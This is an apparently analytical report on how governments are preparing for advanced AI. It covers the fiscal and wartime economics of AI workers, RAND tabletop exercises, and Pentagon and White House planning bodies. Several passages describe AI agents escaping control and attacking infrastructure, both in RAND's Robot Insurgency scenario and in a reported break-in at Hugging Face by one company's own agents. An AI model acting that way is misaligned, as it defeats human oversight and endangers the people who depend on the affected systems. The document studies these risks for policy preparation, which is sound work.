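Research by Autor and Thompson, presented at an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop, suggests a reason. When software takes over the simpler tasks in a job, as proofreading tools did, the remaining work needs more expertise. Those who have it earn more, but the occupation employs fewer people. Beginners usually do the simpler tasks, so if companies stop hiring them, governments may find in ten years that few people have enough experience to check what AI workers produce.

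### What official economists have published

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a January report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, reviews estimates of AI's effect on growth and jobs. The title compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. Because the future is uncertain, the report concentrates on "empirical data that can be seen and measured today", such as investment, performance and adoption. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the report concludes that AI could significantly increase the output of countries that embrace it.

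Relying on measured data keeps the council from making wild forecasts. But the report notes that many of its measures double every few months and that future AI will probably be very different from today's. A treasury cannot work out from current data what to do if AI workers suddenly replace a tenth of its taxpayers, so it needs a scenario.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario exercise that the IMF held in December 2025 with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative at the University of Virginia. Participants assumed that AI would improve rapidly and considered two versions of the next five years. In the baseline, regulation, infrastructure and organisational habits slow AI's spread. In "runaway diffusion", AI spreads quickly through services and industry, and more people lose their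 jobs early on.

Productivity could rise substantially in both versions, but advanced economies would be better placed to benefit. Governments could lose tax revenue from wages just as more people needed support. Barhoumi and colleagues treat AI as a "macro-critical transition", one that could affect a whole economy's stability, and want policies that work under many scenarios. These views are their own, not those of the IMF's board or its member governments.

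They also warn that interest rates may rise before growth does if investors expect a boom. A government whose debt equals a year of national output would eventually pay an extra 1% of output in interest for each percentage point that rates rise, about a third of what the United States spends on defence. Interest rates so far give little sign that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon. The workshop recommended better tools for central banks to judge the right interest rate when prices become harder to interpret.

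*How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, in World Commerce Review, describes four scenarios for the US budget from Dynan and colleagues. In the mildest, AI raises everyone's income by the same proportion, so tax revenue would grow with the economy and the government could afford more defence without raising tax rates. Job losses or a shift of income towards the owners of AI would make the budget much harder to manage.

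### Taxes that depend on wages

The simple example shows how federal revenue could fall even as the country gets richer. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of US federal revenue. If 100 million AI workers lowered wages by 18%, payroll tax revenue would fall by about 18%, which is 6% of all federal revenue. Income tax from wages would fall as well, while the owners of the AI workers would receive about $12 trillion a year.

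Replacing the lost payroll tax would take less than 3% of that $12 trillion, although the taxable profit would be smaller because much of the money would go to chips and electricity. The United States could probably pass such a tax if Congress wanted to. A country that rented its AI workers from American companies would have a harder time, because it would lose taxes on wages at home while the profits went abroad. It could tax the rental payments, but the companies or the US government might threaten to withdraw the workers. That threat would be serious if the country's hospitals and ministries depended on them.

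Wars usually force governments to borrow and raise taxes. A government at war during this transition would have to pay for weapons and support unemployed office workers at the same time, with a tax system built for an economy of wage earners. Governments can reduce this risk by deciding how to tax income from AI before they need the money.

### Taking AI workers for a war

In past wars, governments took people and factories from civilian use, but a government with AI workers would take computing power. This could happen much faster, because a chip used to process insurance claims can be switched to planning supply convoys the same day. AI workers could also return to civilian jobs as soon as the war ended.

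The loss of civilian output could still be large. In one example, the US economy has 100 million AI workers, and 50 million people have moved to tasks that AI can't do. Moving half of the AI workers to the armed forces would reduce civilian output by about 14% if people could quickly return to their old tasks, and by about 19% if they could not. Civilian output would fall by the same amount if an enemy destroyed that many AI workers, but the armed forces would gain nothing.

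Some failures would be more serious than these averages suggest. An advertising company can go a month without its AI workers, but a hospital that uses them to check prescriptions may not be able to operate safely for a day without them. The US Defense Production Act already lets the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones. Before using such powers on computing, the government would need a list of which services depend on AI workers, who could take over the AI workers' jobs, and which uses to cut first.

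At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, 100 million AI workers would also draw roughly 5 to 9 gigawatts of electricity, as much as five to nine large nuclear reactors produce. That is only one or two percent of American electricity, but data centers would concentrate the demand in a few places, where they may compete with arms factories for the same power lines.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe how one shortage leads to another. A country that buys more chips may then lack the electricity or water to use them, and supplies of all three take different lengths of time to expand. A rival can attack whichever is hardest to replace. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones to target data centers as a direct attack of this kind, while cyberattacks and economic pressure can work indirectly. A planner who counts only chips could therefore miss the easiest target, which might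 be a water pump or an electrical transformer.

Clancy and Naugle also compare AI with air power. A country that flies from borrowed airfields can lose them in a crisis, and a country that runs its AI workers in foreign data centers has the same problem. They propose measuring a country's independence by the share of its AI computing power that it controls itself. A country with 2 million AI workers at home and 8 million abroad would score 20%.

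### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

Even a country with all its data centers at home would probably depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade or invasion could stop the supply. *GATE* cites a study that found new chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Those times are for normal conditions, when the necessary machines and engineers are available.

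At GATE's rate of wear, a country with no new chips would have only about 55% of its computing capacity left after two years. The rate comes mainly from failures in one American supercomputer that began operating in 2012, so today's chips may last longer. GATE's default equations also imply that, with research spending unchanged, software would become about three times as efficient over the same two years. The country could then do about 60% more useful computing than at the start, despite the lost chips.

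An interruption in chip supply would not immediately shrink an AI workforce, as long as software researchers kept making progress. But the AI workforce of a rival that could still get chips, as China might from Huawei, would grow much faster.

Suppose the United States began with eight times as much computing power as China and received no new chips, while China doubled its stock every year. If both had equally good software, China would catch up in three years. Doubling would be difficult, because China's chip factories also rely on foreign machines that a war might cut off. Still, to keep its lead under these assumptions, the United States would need factories outside Taiwan to be producing chips in large numbers within three years, so it would have to start building them well before a war.

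## Rehearsing the arrival of AGI: RAND's "Day After" exercises

A president who lost access to Taiwan's chips, or who learned that a rival had a million AI workers, would have to act within days and with very little information. People practise such decisions in RAND's tabletop exercises, structured discussions in which they play officials responding to an invented crisis.

Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. The scenario then jumps forward in time, usually to a worse situation, and the players have to reconsider their response. At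 the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

The designers choose crises that are also signposts, meaning events that show a particular future is becoming more likely. For example, a company's claim to have built AGI gives the president an urgent problem and suggests that larger changes are coming. Most scenarios are set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. Note-takers record which questions the players' decisions depended on, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (advance plans for who does what) they wanted.

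RAND adapted the exercises from a method it has used for more than twenty years. It chose a crisis format because it expects the effects of AGI to be too uncertain for the government to handle mainly through laws passed in advance. Policy would instead develop through a series of emergencies, so officials would benefit from practicing on a few simulated ones.

By October 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios 52 times in total, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the exercises. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later reported hundreds of simulations. Seven of RAND's published reports cover at most 85 games in total, so outsiders can probably examine the results of only a minority of the games.

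### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players learn that somebody has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power companies across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies do not know who is responsible.

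All four groups argued about who had done it, because almost everything else depended on the answer. The table lists the responses Predd and colleagues recorded.

| If the attacker was | Players wanted to | China would be |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | The enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A useful partner |
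| An AI acting on its own | Lock down networks everywhere before it spread | An essential partner |

A government cannot do all of these at once. If American warships were heading for the Taiwan Strait, Chinese engineers would be unlikely to help Americans isolate infected networks. Suppose officials thought there was a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that it was an AI and a 20% chance that it was terrorists. If they acted on the most likely explanation, they would have a 50% chance of being wrong, and might start a war with a country that was itself under attack.

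The players therefore looked for "no-regret" responses, which would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are sensible, but they don't settle what to do about China. The players also favoured more aggressive measures because they worried that more attacks were coming.

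Every group wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. The players did not know which machines were vulnerable or what would happen to the economy if they all stopped. For lack of anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. The list covers whole sectors, such as water, and does not show which pumping station to disconnect first.

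Most of the machines would also belong to private companies, and some would come from foreign manufacturers, so the government would need help from both. Some players wanted physical off switches built into each machine, since an attacker who controls a robot's software can probably ignore a command to turn off. Two groups also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A system that lets an official stop every delivery robot in Los Angeles would be very useful to a hacker, or to a government that wanted to stop a protest.

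A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and taken over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups now wanted to fight back, but they did not know what would work. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. A pulse strong enough to destroy the agents' servers might also destroy the computers of a nearby hospital. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

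One group realised it was planning to coordinate the response over telephone networks that the agents had probably compromised. All four groups wanted backup systems for essentials such as food, finance and health care, and a private channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up in advance. They also wanted someone who could explain the AI's motives, because it is hard to negotiate with or deter an opponent without knowing what it wants.

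Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought citizens should help by destroying dangerous machines, as civil defence volunteers help in a war. Others replied that people might smash equipment the country needed for its recovery. This objection was stronger, at least until the government could publish a reliable list of infected machines, because a crowd cannot easily tell an infected robot from a healthy one.

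A shutdown would be even harder in a country that relied on AI workers, because it might also stop those repairing the damage. In every run, at least some players said defending against such attacks would probably require AI, and they wanted a plan to develop it quickly even while under attack.

The players mainly asked for a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, stronger infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. They were unsure whether the government could do the analysis itself, because most AI experts work for private companies.

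The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides a limited test of the exercises' results, which Predd and colleagues had published almost nine months earlier. The players were right to worry about identifying the attacker. Their imaginary investigators took a week, and OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents. The players also foresaw that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information, and in July two companies identified the agents by comparing their records. But the real agents killed nobody, attacked mainly one company, and explained their aims in thousands of readable messages on a message board, which might have been more useful to investigators than a psychologist of AI.

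### Rivals, viruses and lost jobs

In Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for support. Predd and colleagues ran this scenario six times. The players needed to judge whether these technical claims were true. They wanted a government able to find out, and an established way for officials and AI companies to work together. A real president would have had similar trouble with the dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

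How much time the players thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who expects a machine that will soon design its own successors may think the government has weeks to act, while someone who expects one that can do a competent office worker's job may think it has years. The players who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, and those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

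The players often proposed investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies go faster. Some also suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data, which would make the theft of a model more damaging.

Cyber Surprise, which RAND also ran six times, begins with LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering and is repairing the flaws that American spies have long used to enter Chinese networks. A wave of cyberattacks then hits American banks, factories and telephone companies, and disrupts Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it.

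According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before that access disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. The players had little reliable information about what it could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. They also lacked plans for protecting infrastructure, limiting the economic damage and working with allies.

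Their eagerness to attack is worrying because repairing your own software is about as defensive as a security measure can be. Suppose the United States has access to 1,000 Chinese networks and loses 100 of them a day. Each day it spends deliberating, it loses a tenth of its original access, and after ten days it has none. A country that used a million AI programmers purely for defence could therefore provoke the attack it wanted to prevent. It might reduce this danger by repairing its software gradually, but then its networks would stay vulnerable for longer.

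The players in Viral Uplift face a pandemic that began when someone accidentally released a virus designed with AI. Several governments and other groups are racing to get similar weapons. The report on this scenario covers ten exercises with 119 participants and is part of the series that Predd and colleagues began. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to track who was acquiring such weapons, and they wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning looks like a good investment even to someone who doubts that AI will design viruses, because it would also detect natural ones.

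The players also had to judge whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. The choice depends on whether AI merely helps existing weapon-makers or enables more people to make weapons, which the players also debated. If AI mostly helps a hundred laboratories that already have the skills, intelligence services can try to watch them. If it gives the skills to a million more people, nobody can watch them all, and restricting the models becomes more attractive.

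RAND has also published results from 26 games about the economy, run between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", and the players included business leaders, civil-society leaders and former officials from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They also feared that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist the government. Speeding up the use of AI to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, but slowing down could mean losing ground abroad, and the players found no easy way to resolve this tradeoff.

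The report in Predd and colleagues' series recommends real-time monitoring of the job market and emergency spending that lawmakers approve in advance. For instance, a law might automatically extend unemployment benefits if jobs in the most affected occupations fell by 5% in six months. Congress would have to agree on the threshold beforehand, but it would not have to pass anything during the crisis. The report also recommends that the government test advanced AI itself rather than rely on what the companies tell it.

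Companies could do part of the preparation without waiting for the government. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five exercises, interviews and published research. They suggest that even small businesses could make one executive responsible for AI, list every use of it, and keep a way for people to override it. Insurers and large customers could insist on safety measures. If companies had kept such lists up to date, the officials in Robot Insurgency would have known whom to call about a shutdown.

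In Societal Warfare, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, and the campaign ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The report in Predd and colleagues' series, based on seven games, warns that state and local officials could face these attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. A sheriff who finds a burning transformer outside a data center may not know whether to treat it as vandalism or an act of war.

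European officials ran into some of the same problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had made a mistake and damaging a company it wanted to succeed.

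The ministers had no reliable way to test the model and had to depend on the developer's account. They also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. Then a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but that didn't help with a model anyone could download and run.

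### Eight futures and a workshop in Ottawa

The "Day After" format is good at putting people under pressure, but each exercise explores only one story. Other methods compare several futures at once. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures.

Planners can use such futures in assumption-based planning, which starts from the assumptions a plan depends on. They ask which assumptions could turn out to be false, and what signposts would show this happening. They then look for ways to keep each assumption true, and for precautions in case it fails anyway. Suppose the US government's plans assume that only two or three rich companies will be able to build AGI. One signpost would be a small foreign company matching their models with a tenth of the chips. The government might protect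 the assumption by guarding model weights more closely, and hedge against its failure by preparing defences that would still work if twenty countries had AGI.

RAND has described three of the eight scenarios in its newsletter. In "Cold War 2", many organisations develop AGI, which helps America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is concentrated and the United States becomes more powerful while others trail. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI.

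An official can test a policy by asking how it would do in each scenario. Moving all American AGI into a few guarded data centers might preserve the country's lead in The New '90s. It would achieve much less in Cold War 2, where rivals have their own systems, and in The Corked Bottle the data centers might stand empty. Better-defended power stations would be useful in all three. But reading scenarios doesn't require an official to make decisions under pressure, so he can finish all eight without discovering that he doesn't know who has the authority to shut down a data center.

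The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 that combined scenarios with discussion. It ran the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organisers started from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

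They considered five possible paths for AI's capabilities up to 2030, from almost no progress to AI that far exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Combining these paths with the other two uncertainties could have produced dozens of futures, and they chose five to discuss:

- AI stalls near its current level and becomes easier to control
- AI becomes advanced and mostly controllable, without reaching AGI, but leaves society vulnerable
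- two or more superintelligent systems compete, under human control
- one superintelligent system exists, under somebody's control
- one or more superintelligent systems escape control

The organisers chose these five scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, so the list does not imply a 60% chance of superintelligence. The list also jumps from AI below human level to AI far above it. A government that prepared only for these scenarios would have no plan for a long period with millions of competent AI workers and no superintelligence, which may be the first situation it has to manage.

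Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Their recommendations vary greatly by scenario. If AI stalls, Canada should encourage people to use it and strengthen its cyber defences. If uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, countries should cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. Canada could not do that alone, so they suggest that if the leading AI powers will not cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers can join later. This advice is useful for a middle power, and RAND's exercises, which are designed for an imaginary American cabinet, don't include it.

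### Four years of Intelligence Rising

The story in RAND's exercises turns out much the same whatever the players decide. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers began developing in 2018, players' decisions can change what happens. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. Over simulated years, they compete for researchers, data and computing power, and try to build AI that would radically transform the world.

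*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players very often stole model weights or secret algorithms, and teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but players found it difficult to arrange and even more difficult to trust.

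This gives a fuller picture of a race than a two-hour simulated cabinet meeting can, because the players face real opponents who deceive them. A government could design a strategy and have another team try to defeat it. For example, a team playing China might respond to American export controls by smuggling chips, stealing model weights or threatening Taiwan, and the American team would then have to deal with the consequences.

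The findings rest on the memories of three senior facilitators, whom an independent specialist questioned systematically. The facilitators may remember a dramatic war better than a dull agreement. They designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules assume that AI keeps improving rapidly. They report that running it made them much more worried about an AI race leading to war. They may have learned something about the world, but spending 200 hours on the game may also have reinforced their own assumptions.

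### How much to believe

Exercises are most convincing when they show that people don't know something they should. If a former cabinet official asks who can order a robot manufacturer to disable its products, and nobody in the room can answer, that is a problem even if rogue AI agents never attack Los Angeles, because the country might need the answer after an ordinary cyberattack. The finding is also easy to check, because someone can call the department concerned and ask.

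Sometimes the department will have an answer. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, RAND lists only seven as current or former principals and ten as government staff. The other 33 were analysts, including nine junior ones in one group of 12. Their ignorance of a plan doesn't prove the government lacks one, especially if the plan is secret. The fourth group is better evidence because all 11 of its members had worked in government or still did.

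Games are much less useful for estimating how likely something is. AI agents were the culprits in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because RAND wrote the scenario that way. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* says that RAND's initiative accepts AI that can replace or surpass people as a technically credible possibility. That is a reasonable starting point for contingency planning, but players who begin from it cannot discover that AGI is impossible or disappointing. The Canadian workshop was more balanced in this respect because it included a future in which AI stalls.

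Donors may also influence which dangers get attention. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI, were among the donors who helped pay for the Robot Insurgency work. RAND paid for the games on the economy and Societal Warfare from its own resources. It states that donors have no influence over its findings, but they can still affect which questions researchers have money to study.

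Players' opinions are also easy to mistake for evidence. In Societal Warfare, players concluded that hostile propaganda worked because the public already distrusted the government and AI companies. This was their judgement, perhaps a good one, but the game did not test it on the public. The warnings about unemployment are also judgements. Agreement across 26 games shows that many informed people share the worry, but they may share it because they have read the same articles.

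The small number of runs also limits what the exercises can show. Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise had only six runs each. Even if only half of all possible groups would react to a crisis in a certain way, four groups in a row would all react that way about one time in 16. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, and its analysts decided from the notes which issues had been most important. Gaps that appeared in several scenarios deserve more confidence. One example is the government's inability to judge an AI model for itself, which came up in both the US and European scenarios.

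Players also know that nobody will die. A real president might be more cautious than a retired official playing out a war for two hours, or more aggressive, because voters would demand revenge for 26 deaths. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to one of the other, which suggests that people's own views and habits strongly influence how they play a role.

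Choosing the players more carefully would improve these exercises. In July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives played Washington in an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the AI agent that played Beijing, which was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Legislators who have struggled with a simulated crisis may take a real one more seriously. But an agent trained on past operations could miss a strategy that China has never tried, and a workforce of human-level AI would make new strategies more likely.

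The exercises also tend to give AI to the enemy and leave the government much as it is today. By the time a rival had a million AI programmers, the United States would probably have many of its own. These AI programmers could search the attackers' code for clues, but their mistakes could also mislead the cabinet. A version of Robot Insurgency in which the players had 100,000 AI analysts, all confidently blaming China, would better test how officials might handle such a workforce.

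The lists of missing capabilities also have a practical weakness, because the players do not have to pay for anything. A group with an imaginary budget of $10 billion would have to choose between backup power for hospitals and a laboratory for analysing AI models. A real official would learn more from that choice than from a request for both.

RAND plans to give some future players capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as a quick way to identify an attacker. It could test the effect of this tool by running Robot Insurgency with 20 similar groups and giving the tool to ten of them at random. If nine of those ten avoided threatening China, compared with four of the other ten, that would be fairly good evidence that the tool changed decisions. With 13 players in each two-hour game, the experiment would take about 520 hours of players' time.

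## Official planning in Washington: the AI Futures Steering Committee and the Super Intelligence Force

Players in RAND's exercises repeatedly asked for plans written before the crisis. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, Congress ordered the Pentagon to begin such planning. Section 1535 of the act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a committee of senior officials to prepare for AI "more advanced than any existing" system.

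An earlier Senate bill, S.2604, named the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The later compromise text from House and Senate negotiators, described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, names it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, though four of the committee's six duties still mention AGI.

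The law defines AI and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee will have to decide whether it is preparing for software that can do most office jobs or for a machine more intelligent than any human.

### Thirteen officials and six duties

AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, co-chair the committee. The other named members are the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for procurement, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. The defense secretary can add others.

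The committee has to:

- write a policy for testing, adopting and governing AI beyond anything that exists, including AGI
- forecast which models, chips and other technologies could lead to AGI
- assess what rivals might do with AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI
- analyse how advanced AI would affect commanders, training and resources
- write a strategy for adopting such AI safely, including ways for people to override it
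- develop defences against enemies who use it

Most of the questions that a human-level workforce raises would fit on this list. For instance, the forecast has to cover the infrastructure needed to run new AI systems "at a scale projected necessary for future capacity". Staff could read that broadly and estimate how many AI workers the Pentagon would want in a war, how many chips they would need, and who owns those chips, or they could read it narrowly and write only a paragraph about electricity.

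The list omits the under secretary for policy, who oversees defence strategy and reviews war plans, and the under secretary for personnel and readiness, who is responsible for recruitment and training. Hegseth could add them both. If he does not, the committee may plan for a large AI workforce without the official who manages personnel.

### No public sign of a meeting

Hegseth had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that he had done so or that the committee had met. No later announcement had turned up by early December. He may still have met the deadline without announcing it, because the law does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public when the committee starts work. The Congressional Research Service's summary for lawmakers, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence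 Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), came out six days after the deadline and does not mention whether the committee exists.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee continues until 31 December 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. If all 13 named officials attended three two-hour meetings, they would spend a combined 78 hours on the subject. RAND's players had spent more than 1,400 hours on AGI crises by October 2025. The officials would leave most of the work to others, but the law gives the committee no staff or money of its own. They might also send subordinates to the meetings, and the subordinates could write a report that satisfies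 Congress but leaves the hardest disagreements for later.

Similar committees have helped the Pentagon make progress on software and autonomous systems, so this one could still be useful if its chairs took an interest. Congress can also keep asking about it, as Senator Jim Banks did in March 2026 when he requested a briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans for the committee. Basumallik and colleagues think the 11 months after the report could matter more than the report itself, since the members would have time to carry out its recommendations, but Congress has not required them to produce anything during those months.

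The members would also work for Hegseth, who has largely made up his mind. In a memo of 9 January 2026, he wrote that "speed wins" and that the Pentagon must accept imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. A general who concluded that the department should wait for better safeguards would have to contradict him.

Section 1533 of the same act may affect an AI workforce more directly. It requires a separate team to write, by June 2027, a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The department must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028, the day after the steering committee ends. The committee would therefore probably have to write a policy for AGI without results from the Pentagon's standard tests of much weaker systems.

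A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. This threshold makes sense for chatbots but could miss an AI workforce. For example, 30 officers in one headquarters might run 50,000 AI workers that plan supply routes and draft orders. If only people count as users, that system has 30 users and is exempt from the mandatory assessment. A second threshold, based on computing power or the number of copies running, would cover it.

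### The accord and the Force

The White House has acted faster and more publicly. On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives, and six of them signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord asks companies with advanced models for four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do, including whether the models unintentionally hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should oversee everything.

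The second layer could have helped in July, because an internal team might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump described it only as "morally binding". It might gain some legal force indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

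The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, only Google and Meta joined. The accord is about models, but companies that mainly rent chips to others are also relevant, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If one of them lost control of a million AI workers, the quickest way to stop the workers might be for the owners of the data centers to cut the power.

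On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. According to his post, which RedState (2026) reproduces, its task is to coordinate the federal government so that America "continues to lead the World". The post names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the office that manages federal employment. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

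The White House has released few details, so most of what is known comes from press accounts of the Force's charter. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton chairs the Force and the other three are vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. David Sacks, who previously led the administration's AI policy, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. Its report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation.

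The Force has 120 days to report, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. Counting from the announcement, its report is due by 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's. Michael belongs to both bodies. The department also put him in charge of the Pentagon's AI office in August 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. He could keep the two reports consistent, but the person in charge of AI adoption would then have a large say in both assessments of whether adoption is happening too fast.

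The Force is considering a question that follows directly from the July break-in, which is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. A duty to report attacks would not have helped much at first, because OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. Requiring companies to report warning signs might have helped more, since an official who heard about the security alert in June could have asked why the test was still running.

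Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, has mentioned its methods and those of the Federal Reserve as examples to follow with AI. The Fed requires large banks to show each year that they could survive a hypothetical recession. A similar test for AI might ask a power company how it would cope if its AI workers all stopped for a week, or ask the Navy what it would do if an enemy suddenly had a million good programmers. Bank tests work partly because everybody agrees how to measure a bank's capital, and there is no equally good measure of how well an organisation would manage without its AI.

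Clayton also told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", Reuters reported. If the Force treats this as settled, it will probably spend more time on keeping the American lead than on deciding what to do with it. None of the reported topics covers how many AI workers the government could run, or which public services it would cut to run them in a war. Kupor would be well placed to consider how AI workers would fit in with the government's two million civilian employees.

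Democrats have criticised the Force as a poor substitute for enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. The complaint is fair because a president can ignore or abolish his own task force at any time. But the Force has a better chance than the steering committee of getting a quick decision, since Vance and Hegseth are members and its report goes straight to Trump.

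Vance, Hegseth and Clayton could also use those 120 days to rehearse by playing RAND's Robot Insurgency game themselves. They would quickly find out which of them thought he had the authority to shut down a network of delivery robots. Their own answers would be more useful than those of analysts playing their roles.

### When everything is "Super Intelligence"

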